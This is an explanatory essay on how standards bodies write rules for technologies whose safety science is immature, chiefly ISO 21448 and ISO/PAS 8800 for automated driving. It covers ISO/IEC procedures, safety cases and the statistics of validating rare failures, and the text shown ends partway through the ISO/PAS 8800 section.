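# Writing standards before the science is settled: automated driving, security evaluation and frontier AI

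## What a standard needs to know, and what standards bodies do when it is not known

A technical standard is a published set of rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product, a service or a way of working. Standards specify the pitch of a screw thread, the width of a shipping container and how a laboratory keeps its records. Following one is usually voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the older International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, publish the best-known international standards. The IEC covers electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Industry associations, testing companies and groups of governments also write standards.

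Most standards record what engineers already know how to do, but some committees have had to write before that knowledge existed. Automated driving produced three such documents: ISO 21448, on vehicle functions that can cause harm even when nothing has broken; ISO/PAS 8800, on machine learning in road vehicles; and UL 4600, from the American organisation UL, on autonomous products. The Common Criteria, which governments have used since the 1990s to evaluate the security of IT products, were also written when nobody could measure how secure a product was. Companies and regulators now face the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

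### How a standard comes about, and what gives it force

ISO and IEC follow written procedures, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. The current edition merges the two organisations' rules and is the first to apply to both without separate supplements (ISO/IEC, 2026). It took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026).

A project normally starts with a proposal, which needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members (national bodies that have undertaken to work on the subject). Four or five of those members, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts. The experts write a draft in a working group, the national bodies comment on it, and the committee's chair decides whether there is consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached through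 a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. Unanimity is not required, so objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto a draft. The committee's leadership alone judges whether an objection is weighty enough to count as sustained opposition.

Consensus of this kind shows what the parties will accept, but it is only indirect evidence that a method is sound. A committee can agree on a method that nobody has validated, and it can fail to agree on a sound one that would cost several members money. Where engineers have long experience of a technology, the agreed methods are usually close to sound ones, because bad rules soon lead to broken parts. In a young field, committees get little such feedback.

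A voluntary standard can gain force in several ways. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed, with exceptions, to base their technical regulations on existing international standards. National standards bodies can adopt ISO or IEC standards as their own, and legislators can cite a standard in a statute. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The EU has chosen this approach for AI too. Commercial pressure often comes before legal force, for example when a carmaker writes a standard into its contracts with suppliers. A court can also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. ISO's drafting policy does not allow its standards to require certification by an outside body, so any such requirement comes from a law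 or a customer.

### Three kinds of requirement

Standards writers can require a maker to reach a measured result, follow a process or make an argument. Many standards combine these requirements, which depend on different amounts of scientific knowledge.

Crash helmet testing shows what is needed before a standard can require a measured result. A laboratory drops the helmet, with a dummy head inside, onto an anvil and records the peak acceleration, which must stay under a limit. The limit is meaningful only if researchers have found a quantity that tracks injury, engineers have built a test that gives the same result in different laboratories, and there is evidence for setting the limit at that value rather than another. If the measured quantity tracks injury poorly, a helmet can pass the test and still fail to prevent head injuries.

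Process requirements suit cases where inspecting the finished item is impossible or destructive. A hospital cannot test each surgical instrument for sterility without contaminating it, so it holds the instruments in steam at a set temperature for a set time and keeps a record. Microbiologists know how heat and time affect the survival of spores, so the hospital can infer from the procedure that the instruments are sterile. Software engineers have good reasons to think that documented design and code review reduce faults, but no one can calculate a failure rate from the amount of review. Compliance with a software process therefore shows that the maker took care, but not how much that care reduced faults.

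When neither a pass mark nor a trusted process is available, a committee can still require the maker to explain, with evidence, why the product is safe enough. Assessors then judge the product by the quality of the maker's case, an approach called argument-based assurance. The committee needs to know much less about the product to write such a requirement, but assessors must have a fair idea of how products of that type fail in order to notice a missing hazard or an irrelevant test.

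### The safety case

The usual form of such an argument is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Both limits matter, since a case for a bus on a private road is no case for the same bus on a motorway. An invented example, for a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus, shows the parts:

- Claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to run without a driver on the campus loop, by day, at up to 20 km/h.
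- Argument: the main hazard is hitting a pedestrian; the shuttle needs 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so it will stop in time if it detects people at 15 metres.
- Evidence: brake tests confirmed the 8 metres, and in 5,000 staged crossings the shuttle detected the pedestrian at 15 metres or more every time.
- Assumption: the people on the loop resemble the volunteers in the staged crossings.

A real safety case has hundreds of such steps, but an assessor can already find weaknesses in these four lines. The 5,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they look. A detector that missed one crossing in 1,670 would still have about a 5% chance of completing them without a miss, and with 200 people a day crossing in front of the shuttle, it would miss somebody about every eight days. Late detection need not mean a collision, given the 7 metres in hand, but the safety case would need a separate argument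 for that. The assumption is a bigger problem. Many people at a hospital use wheelchairs or crutches, and if the volunteers were healthy adults on foot, the test provides no evidence of how well the detector works for these patients. A standard that required only 5,000 successful crossings would have hidden this problem. Writing the assumption down exposes it, provided that the maker thinks to do so and someone competent reads it.

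### Why machine learning resists ordinary standardization

In machine learning, engineers choose an architecture and run an algorithm that adjusts its numerical parameters, the weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. They use this method mostly when they cannot write the rule that turns an input into an output. Nobody can specify, in terms of pixel values, what counts as a pedestrian. A standard for a conventional component can start from a specification and provide a way to check whether the component meets it, but for a pedestrian detector, the collection of labelled images has to take the place of the specification.

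*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, traces much of the difficulty to this substitution. Safety engineers ordinarily state their assumptions and then verify that the system works whenever those assumptions hold. In a learned system, the assumptions are built into the architecture and training data, and the test data add further assumptions about where the system may operate. The hospital shuttle's detector would contain its assumption about crutches even if no engineer had noticed it.

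Learning from data also undermines the reuse of approved parts. Makers of conventional machinery can qualify a component once and build it into many products. Developers of driving software often take a large general-purpose model trained by someone else and train it further for their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, Ullrich and colleagues conclude that it makes any earlier validation of the general model obsolete, and that developers must assure the finished unit afresh. A committee therefore cannot rely on a certificate for the general model, and developers must assure the unit again after any later training on new data.

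A third problem is that test results may not hold outside the conditions of the test. It may snow in a city whose training images were all taken in summer, or an authority may change what a road marking means, so that the same image now calls for a different response. Researchers know that such shifts degrade performance, but according to Ullrich and colleagues, they do not yet know how biased, shifted or poor-quality data affect safety. Out-of-distribution detection is a partial remedy. This software tests the assumption that inputs resemble the training data, which would otherwise go unchecked on the road, and flags unfamiliar inputs so that the vehicle can take precautions. The detector is itself statistical and will miss some cases.

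Redundancy, the classic answer in safety engineering, is less reassuring than usual for neural networks. If two independent devices each fail once in a thousand demands, both will fail on the same demand once in a million. But two neural networks trained on the same images may well miss the same pedestrians, in which case their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. The survey lists the effect of redundant models and data on safety among the open research questions.

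The survey does not anticipate formal safety proofs for systems this complex at present, and it questions whether such proofs are even the right goal. It proposes "data-driven AI safety assurance", in which engineers explore how a system behaves, observe where an assumption fails, and then either narrow the conditions of use or change the method. It argues that developers already work in much this way when they pursue performance. This is a sensible description of good practice, but it is still a long way from a rule. The survey leaves the refinement of the concept to future research and gives no numerical threshold at which a developer may stop exploring. A committee in 2024 could have used it to list matters to consider, but hardly to set a pass mark.

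For a learned driving system, a measured result is reliable only to the extent that the test data match conditions on the road, and a process requirement has no science behind it comparable to the microbiology that supports sterilisation requirements. The remaining option is for the maker to argue that the system is safe. Such an argument can at least allow for uncertainty, because the maker can state an unproved assumption and say what will happen if it fails.

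### What a committee can publish in the meantime

ISO and IEC have no procedure for deciding that a question is scientifically open. They do have several types of document, which differ in how much agreement they need and how long they last. An International Standard is the full standard. A Technical Specification (TS) and a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) are provisional specifications: they may contain requirements, as a full standard may, but need less agreement, and committees expect to replace or withdraw them. A Technical Report carries information only, without requirements or recommendations. ISO/IEC set these terms:

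| Document | When a committee may use it | Approval | Review and lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | The committee has reached consensus | At least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against; 12-week ballot, then normally a 6-week ballot on the final draft | First review within 5 years; each confirmation lasts up to 12 years; no maximum life |
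| Technical Specification | The subject is still under development, or a draft full standard has failed its ballot | Two-thirds of participating members voting; 8-week ballot | Same as for an International Standard |
| Publicly Available Specification | There is an urgent market need | Simple majority of participating members voting; 8-week ballot | At most 6 years, then conversion into another type or automatic withdrawal |
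| Technical Report | The committee wants to publish information or a rationale | Simple majority of participating members voting; 8-week ballot | Same as for an International Standard |

Abstentions, and votes against that lack supporting comments, do not count in any of these ballots. If 30 participating members vote and no other country does, a full standard needs 23 votes in favour, because eight against would exceed a quarter. A TS needs 20, and a PAS needs 16. A PAS can thus be published even if nearly half of the countries that work on the subject vote against it.

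The difference in speed is just as large. The 8-week ballot is the only compulsory stage for a PAS, whereas a full standard normally goes through successive drafts and two ballots. ISO now gives every project 36 months to reach approval, with one extension of up to a year for International Standards, and will cancel projects that overrun. Scientific disputes can last longer than that, but the Directives allow a committee that cannot resolve the technical issues in time to publish a TS while it continues to seek agreement.

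The review dates in the table are newer than the rest and apply from 1 May 2027. Each document will then receive a "stability date", the year until which users can expect it to stay unchanged. Under the earlier rules (ISO/IEC, 2024), a PAS lasted three years in ISO, with one possible extension of three more, and two years in IEC, with one possible extension of two more. ISO's maximum is still six years, but a committee no longer has to decide after three whether to extend a PAS, unless it chooses an earlier date.

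The change is larger for a TS. Committees previously had to review a TS within three years of publication and, if possible, turn it into a full standard. For the joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC (2024) recommended a single confirmation and a life of six years. Under the new rules, a TS can run for five years, and its committee can then renew it any number of times for up to twelve years each. Committees may set shorter periods, and are supposed to consider how mature the subject is when they do, but only the PAS now has an expiry date that its committee cannot postpone.

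The new rules are stricter in one respect. Until this year, a committee whose draft full standard had failed its ballot could publish the text as a PAS with a simple majority. ISO has removed that option. The committee can still publish the text as a TS, but needs two-thirds of the participating members to approve it.

### Too early and too late

A committee that issues a full standard on an unproven method risks making a mistake that is hard to correct. Suppose it required pedestrian detectors to find 99% of the people in a fixed set of images. Developers would tune their systems to those images, and buyers would assume that certified detectors performed as well on real streets. National adoption and supply contracts would spread the figure, and companies that had bought tools to meet it would have reason to defend it at the next review. Under the Directives, neither a PAS nor a TS may conflict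 with an existing International Standard, so researchers with a better method that contradicted the old one could not publish it through ISO, even provisionally, until the committee had revised or withdrawn its text. Competing PAS on the same subject, however, may coexist. Ullrich and colleagues have this danger in mind when they favour open standards and regulations that act as guidelines without legal force and leave room for new approaches.

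Delaying a standard also causes problems. Without a common document, each carmaker sets its own tests, a supplier with ten customers may have to satisfy ten sets of tests, and nobody can compare the results. A firm that tests more thoroughly than its rivals pays for the extra testing but has no recognised evidence of it to show buyers. After an accident, a court or regulator has no agreed account of what a careful developer would have done, and may have to judge the company by its own practice. Guidelines without legal force reduce these problems only if enough companies follow them.

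A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) limits the damage of a premature rule by expiring, but it expires after a fixed time, regardless of how far research has progressed. If the subject is still unsettled after six years, the committee can convert the PAS into a Technical Specification with the agreement of two-thirds of its voting members, and can then keep confirming the provisional text indefinitely. Without that majority, it can keep the material as a Technical Report, without the requirements, or let it lapse, and the companies that had organised their work around it would go back to writing their own rules.

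## A vehicle function that works as designed and is still unsafe: ISO 21448

Carmakers had a safety standard for electronics before they began to automate driving. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, deals with faults such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers who follow it list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They rate each hazard by severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest measures against faults. Engineers need a specification to use this method, because they can recognise a malfunction only as a departure from specified behaviour.

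Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is heading west on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road and a grey van stopped in its lane. The camera has no fault and the software runs as written, but glare hides the van's outline. The software classifies the lane as empty, and the car hits the van without braking. ISO 26262 would have covered the case if a loose connector had cut off the camera's image instead.

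*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and gives a simpler example of the same gap. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 leads to no safety requirement about potholes. Werling and colleagues also object that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they find. However much engineers improve a pedestrian detector, it will still miss somebody under some combination of conditions.

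ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in what engineers specified or in what the system can do. It excludes functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have well-trusted verification methods, so the committee deliberately wrote it for functions that lacked them.

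Low sun is a problem on the road. In March 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to EcoloAuto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*. The regulator's report, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, describes crashes in which the system did not detect that common road conditions were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Such an upgrade often precedes a recall, but it is not a finding that the system is defective.

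### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and four groups of scenarios

ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the engineers gave the vehicle no instruction, or the wrong one, for a situation. One example in the draft that national bodies voted on (ISO, 2021) is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's poor contrast in glare.

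Either can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition, a specific feature of a scenario, sets off the hazardous reaction. In the winter example, the low sun is the triggering condition and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. This becomes a hazardous event only because a van is standing in the lane, and it causes harm only if nobody steers or brakes in time. Engineers can interrupt this chain at several points, for instance with a second type of sensor or an earlier warning to the driver.

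The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while an assistance system steers. It does not cover attaching a false hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor, which the 2021 draft calls "feature abuse".

The standard sorts all the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | Area 1: the car brakes for a van in ordinary daylight | Area 2: tests have shown that the car misses grey vans in low sun |
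| **Unknown to the developer** | Area 4: a situation nobody considered, which the car handles well | Area 3: a situation nobody considered, in which the car behaves dangerously |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes this as identifying hazards, which moves them from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating them, which moves them from area 2 to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One hazardous scenario that occurs every sunny evening can pose more risk than a thousand that each occur once a decade.

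### From specification to monitoring on the road

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard set out a loop, which a developer may go through many times before release.

In the specification, the engineers describe what the braking function should do, which sensors it uses and what its known limits are. They also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate.

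The engineers then analyse what harm the function could do, whatever the cause. An emergency brake can fail to act, or it can act for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. They set a limit on the acceptable risk for each hazard that could injure someone and that people cannot generally control. Next they search for causes in the sensors, the planning algorithms, the brakes and the likely forms of misuse. This search should identify low sun as a possible cause.

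The engineers then judge whether the function's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes two tests from the standard. The residual risk, which remains after all protective measures, must be lower than the acceptance criteria. There must also be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". The second test matters because the average risk can be low even when the risk to one group is high. A shuttle that hardly ever hits anyone but regularly fails to detect wheelchair users could pass the first test and would fail the second.

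**Modification.** If the response is unacceptable, engineers can change the system, for example by adding radar or retraining the detector on images with glare. They can also stop the function from operating when the sun is low, have it hand control to the driver, or make misuse harder. Any of these changes alters the specification, and the analysis starts again.

Restrictions and handovers work only if the car can detect the conditions that require them. Henriksson and colleagues recommend that developers who follow the standard add an out-of-distribution detector, which they call a supervisor. They tested three supervisors on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar photographs from one collection, the supervisors also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones. These were not road scenes, and newer methods may do better, but a driver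 would soon ignore a warning that sounded so often. Tesla also had difficulty detecting poor visibility on the road. It updated its detection after the fatal crash, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

To verify the function in known scenarios, the engineers draw up a test strategy and justify the methods they choose. They test the sensors, the planning algorithm and the brakes separately, then the whole vehicle. For low sun, this could mean track tests at sunset and simulations with artificial glare.

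The scenarios in Area 3 are unknown, so developers cannot test them from a list. They search for them by driving long distances on public roads and randomly varying the conditions of simulations. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a companion standard on scenario-based evaluation, has an annex on constrained random testing, which randomly varies conditions within set limits to find critical scenarios that nobody had listed.

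Someone reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release, based on whether the argument as a whole shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

After release, the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles in use, evaluate any problems and resolve them. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. The reliability of that check depends on the data the manufacturer collects. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA noted that limits in the company's internal data and labelling had prevented a uniform analysis of crashes, which it believes could have led to under-reporting.

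### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The developer has to show at release that the risk is low enough, and the standard provides two terms for this. An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable. A validation target is a value used to argue that the system meets that criterion. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) describes it as an amount of testing, in hours or representative miles.

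The 2021 draft gives two examples of how to set a criterion. A developer can derive a tolerable accident rate from traffic statistics, or compare the new function with something drivers already cope with. An unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system might be acceptable if it moves the car no more than a gust of side wind does. The 2022 standard also lists several general principles: a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones; its safety benefits should outweigh its added risks; the developer should reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable; or the technology should add little to the death rate people already face. The developer chooses which principle to apply, and the resulting limits can differ widely.

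Guidelines for civil aircraft require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Putze and colleagues found no comparable figure in ISO 21448, and its clauses on hazards, causes and test strategy do not require developers to quantify risk. The committee also dropped the graded ratings of ISO 26262. When developers select hazards for further work, they ignore exposure and check only whether severity and controllability are zero. Putze and colleagues consider this a step backwards and object that the standard gives no general reason for it.

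### The arithmetic of a rare event

A committee might have set a numerical limit on deaths and told developers to drive until they had shown that they met it. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far they would have to drive.

Let p be the probability of a death in one mile of driving. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which for a small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, the developer must drive so far that a car with rate p would have killed someone with probability C. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C gives the distance:

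n = −ln(1 − C) / p

There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

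This is the best case. If one death occurs during the test, the same formula, extended to allow for it, requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years, during which it would be involved in about 96 deaths. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. A developer who retrained the detector after five years could not simply count the earlier miles, because, as Ullrich and colleagues argued, further training makes earlier validation of learned components obsolete.

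Test-driving is more practical for measuring more frequent events. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and in about two months a hundred cars could drive the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed to show that they match that rate. But deaths are the main concern, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about them before release.

Developers can reduce the distance by testing for something that happens more often than a death. An annex to ISO 21448 shows how, with a formula that multiplies four quantities:

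tolerable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × probability that the situation is dangerous × probability that nobody controls it × probability of injury

In an example with invented numbers, a developer accepts one injury per 100 million hours from unnecessary emergency braking on a motorway. Another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to stop in time in 5% of those, and 10% of the collisions injure someone. One unnecessary braking in 2,000 then leads to an injury, so the car may brake unnecessarily once in 50,000 hours. The formula for n gives a validation target of about 150,000 hours without any unnecessary braking, which a hundred cars driving continuously could complete in two months. Testing for the injury itself would require 300 million hours, which would take the same cars more than 340 years.

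Developers can also concentrate testing on the situations that matter and skip the uneventful miles between them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide an overall criterion into targets for classes of scenario and test each class in simulation, on a track or on the road. In a week of simulation, a car can encounter a stopped van in low sun more often than it would in a lifetime of driving.

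Each of these ways of reducing test miles relies on an assumption, such as that 10% is the right figure for close followers, that simulated glare affects the software as real glare does, or that the list of scenario classes is nearly complete. No test in the programme checks all these assumptions, so the developer has to justify them in an argument that the assessor has to read. If the committee had required developers to show safety by testing alone, nobody could have finished the tests.

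### How the provisional version became a full standard

Work on the document began in 2016. ISO published it in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), a provisional document with an expiry date. The industry grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the PAS was mainly for levels 1 and 2, at which the system assists and the driver must keep watching the road. At levels 3 and 4 the system drives in certain conditions, and at level 5 it drives everywhere. ISO (2019) allowed developers to consider the PAS for the higher levels but warned that additional measures might be necessary.

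National bodies voted on a draft of the full standard between January and April 2021. ISO published the full standard on 30 June 2022 and withdrew the PAS the same day. The provisional version had lasted almost three and a half years, slightly longer than the initial three-year term under the rules of the time but well short of the six-year maximum.

The contents lists show what the committee changed in between:

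| | PAS, January 2019 | Full standard, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |
| Automation levels | Mainly 1 and 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Clause 6.5 | Specification of a validation target | Specification of acceptance criteria for the residual risk |
| Clause 7 | Triggering events | Potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions |
| Known scenarios | Verification of sensors, algorithms, actuators and the whole system | The same, with an added sub-clause on residual risk |
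| Operation after release | No clause | Clause 13 |
| Annexes | 24 pages | 121 pages |

Clause 13 is the clearest addition. The 2019 PAS ended with the release decision, as if a developer could finish searching for unknown scenarios before selling the car. Under the full 2022 standard, the developer continues the search once the car is in traffic. The change to clause 6.5 is also important. Under the PAS, the developer set a testing target directly from the hazard. Under the full standard, the developer must first state how much risk is tolerable, so an assessor can check whether the testing target follows from it.

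The binding part of the document changed much less. In the PAS, only the short statements of objectives at the start of each clause were normative, and a company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them. Putze and colleagues found that the requirements in the 2022 text, the sentences with "shall", were still confined to the objectives. They describe these requirements as abstract, unspecific and rather sparse compared with those of ISO 26262 or the aviation guidelines. Most of the growth was in the annexes, which contain non-binding guidance. One annex in the 2021 draft spends about twenty pages on ways to structure a safety argument as a diagram. The document's description changed accordingly, from guidance on design and testing measures in the scope of the PAS to "a general argument framework and guidance" in the full standard.

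The vocabulary was still unsettled in the 2022 edition, even though its foreword lists clearer definitions, particularly of the hazard model, among the main changes. Putze and colleagues traced the definitions and found that "hazard" depends on "hazardous behaviour", a term that the standard never defines and that its diagrams explain in terms of hazards. They conclude that SOTIF itself, the aim of the standard, is not clearly defined, and they propose a fix that starts from the concept of harm.

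ISO 21448 became part of the route to legal approval within about a year of publication. Its binding content is a list of objectives that its users must argue they have met. According to Putze and colleagues, the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires auditors to be competent in the standard, and under the German regulation on autonomous vehicles, a manufacturer that complies with it meets the requirement for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

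In October 2025 ISO marked the standard for revision, well before the five years that its rules allow for a first review. A working group began to study a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026, and the committee draft and national ballots are still to come. The scope that ISO lists for the project is so far identical to that of the 2022 edition, including the phrase "general argument framework".

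### Unknown scenarios and missing component requirements

The main objection to ISO 21448 is that it does not tell developers how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts, and that they cannot show that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating test scenarios, notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. Any such method is difficult because the benefit of searching for unknown scenarios depends on how the risk is spread among them. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown hazardous scenarios and each occurs once in 100 million miles, so that together they occur once in 100,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will meet about ten of them, and if the engineers fix all ten,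 the remaining 990 will still occur about once in 101,000 miles. If the same total risk came from only ten scenarios, each occurring once in a million miles, the same test would probably expose six of them, and fixing those would remove more than half of the risk.

The developer does not know in advance which case applies but can get a clue from the test record. If nearly every hazardous encounter is of a new kind, many more kinds probably remain, and if the same kinds keep recurring, the search is nearly complete. Statisticians can estimate the rate of unseen scenarios from the number that have turned up exactly once. This estimate helps the developer decide whether to keep searching, but it cannot show that the remaining rate is as low as the death rate in human driving. Even a test that found nothing new would have to run for about 275 million miles to support that claim.

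In December 2025, a researcher objected in a system safety mailing list thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation treats the car as if its mileage were the only thing anyone knew about it. Nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, the researcher argued, so it is more realistic to ask how much accident-free driving adds to the developer's existing confidence. Test-driving is more useful on this view, but the existing confidence has to come from the safety argument, and engineers who never thought of low sun will be too confident from the start.

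Developers can also restrict where the car operates. BMW's system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where there are fewer kinds of scenario to discover and collisions are less severe. After release, developers can keep collecting evidence. If 100,000 customers each drove 10,000 miles a year with a function switched on, they would cover 275 million miles in about 100 days. Monitoring can therefore provide evidence that no test programme can, but any deaths in the data are those of customers and other road users.

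Werling and colleagues complain that the standard suggests breaking down a vehicle-level criterion into component requirements for level 3 and above but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". They see less of a problem at the lower levels, where the driver can usually correct a mistake. A lane-keeping system might be allowed one failure in 1,000 hours, which a developer could confirm with about 3,000 failure-free hours. At level 3 the driver is no longer watching, so the sensors and software must be far more reliable than any practical test of the whole car can show. The 2022 edition extended the standard's scope to level 3 and above, where its guidance on numbers was weakest.

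The formula in the annex does not solve the problem. Putze and colleagues point out that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same injury, while the formula deals with one. In the motorway example, if sudden swerving could cause the same collisions as unnecessary braking, the two would have to share the tolerable rate, and with an equal split each target would double to 300,000 hours. The probabilities also depend on the car itself. A system designed to favour motorways, or one that can only follow another vehicle, will encounter ice falling from lorries more often than a human driver does, so the developer cannot take the figure directly from general traffic data. Putze and colleagues replace the formula with a sum over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event. The sum gives a valid upper limit on the harm if the list of combinations is complete, so unknown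 scenarios are still a problem. They leave the question of how to estimate its many terms to future research.

Werling and colleagues address this problem through the system's design. In a simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes when at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the small sample, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the developer would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data. BMW used a framework built on such methods to obtain approval for its system. A manufacturer can therefore derive component figures from a vehicle-level limit, though BMW had to supply most of the method itself.

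The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar work on different principles. If heavy spray from a lorry blinded both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 10,000, the vote would fail about ten times as often as calculated, and there would be a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters contained no such case. BMW's framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures. A developer who follows only ISO 21448 has to decide what evidence on simultaneous failures is enough, and then persuade an assessor.

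## A provisional specification for machine learning in cars: ISO/PAS 8800

Developers who follow ISO 21448 have to work out for themselves how to show that a learned component is good enough. ISO's next document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers such components. According to its introduction, the uses of AI in vehicles are so varied and the state of the art changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. The document instead offers principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument, the argument part of a safety case.

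ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a 172-page Publicly Available Specification (PAS), in December 2024. It applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It deals mainly with machine learning, but not with the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Jama Software (2025), a supplier of engineering tools, points out that developers must still analyse hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and turn to the PAS once they have assigned a safety requirement to an AI component. The PAS also covers functions that ISO 21448 leaves out because they need no awareness of the vehicle's surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

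### What a company can conform to

Clauses 7 to 15 contain the binding text. Each has objectives, general requirements and a list of work products, the documents that a developer must produce. A company can show that it met the objectives and has the documents, but the PAS sets no risk limit for its product to meet. Two companies could both conform even if one's detector missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and the other's missed one in 100,000, provided that each argued convincingly that its rate was low enough for its vehicle.

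Much therefore depends on whoever judges the argument. Clause 8 has a sub-clause on evaluating the argument, and a non-binding annex of about 14 pages gives an example of how to structure one. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, goes further and applies the PAS to an object detector, though it does not address all the requirements.

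### From root cause to unsafe output

Clause 6 contains a causal model of how errors in an AI system arise and lead to harm. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a model of this type, which fits the case of a car that fails to detect a grey van in low sun. The training data contain too few photographs taken in low sun (the root cause), so the network responds weakly to outlines in glare (the insufficiency). When the sun is low one winter afternoon, the network classifies the van's lane as empty (the error). If the software that processes the network's output does not detect the error, the car fails to brake.

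As under ISO 21448, developers can intervene at each step. The model also separates errors from failures. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in three consecutive frames only once in a million, and a car that needs one detection in three would be fairly safe. But glare lasts longer than three frames and can cause several misses in a row, so the developer must find out when the misses occur before using that figure.

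### Requirements for a learned component

A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for a learned component. Engineers have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden, and how many successive misses the car can tolerate. Burton writes the result as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

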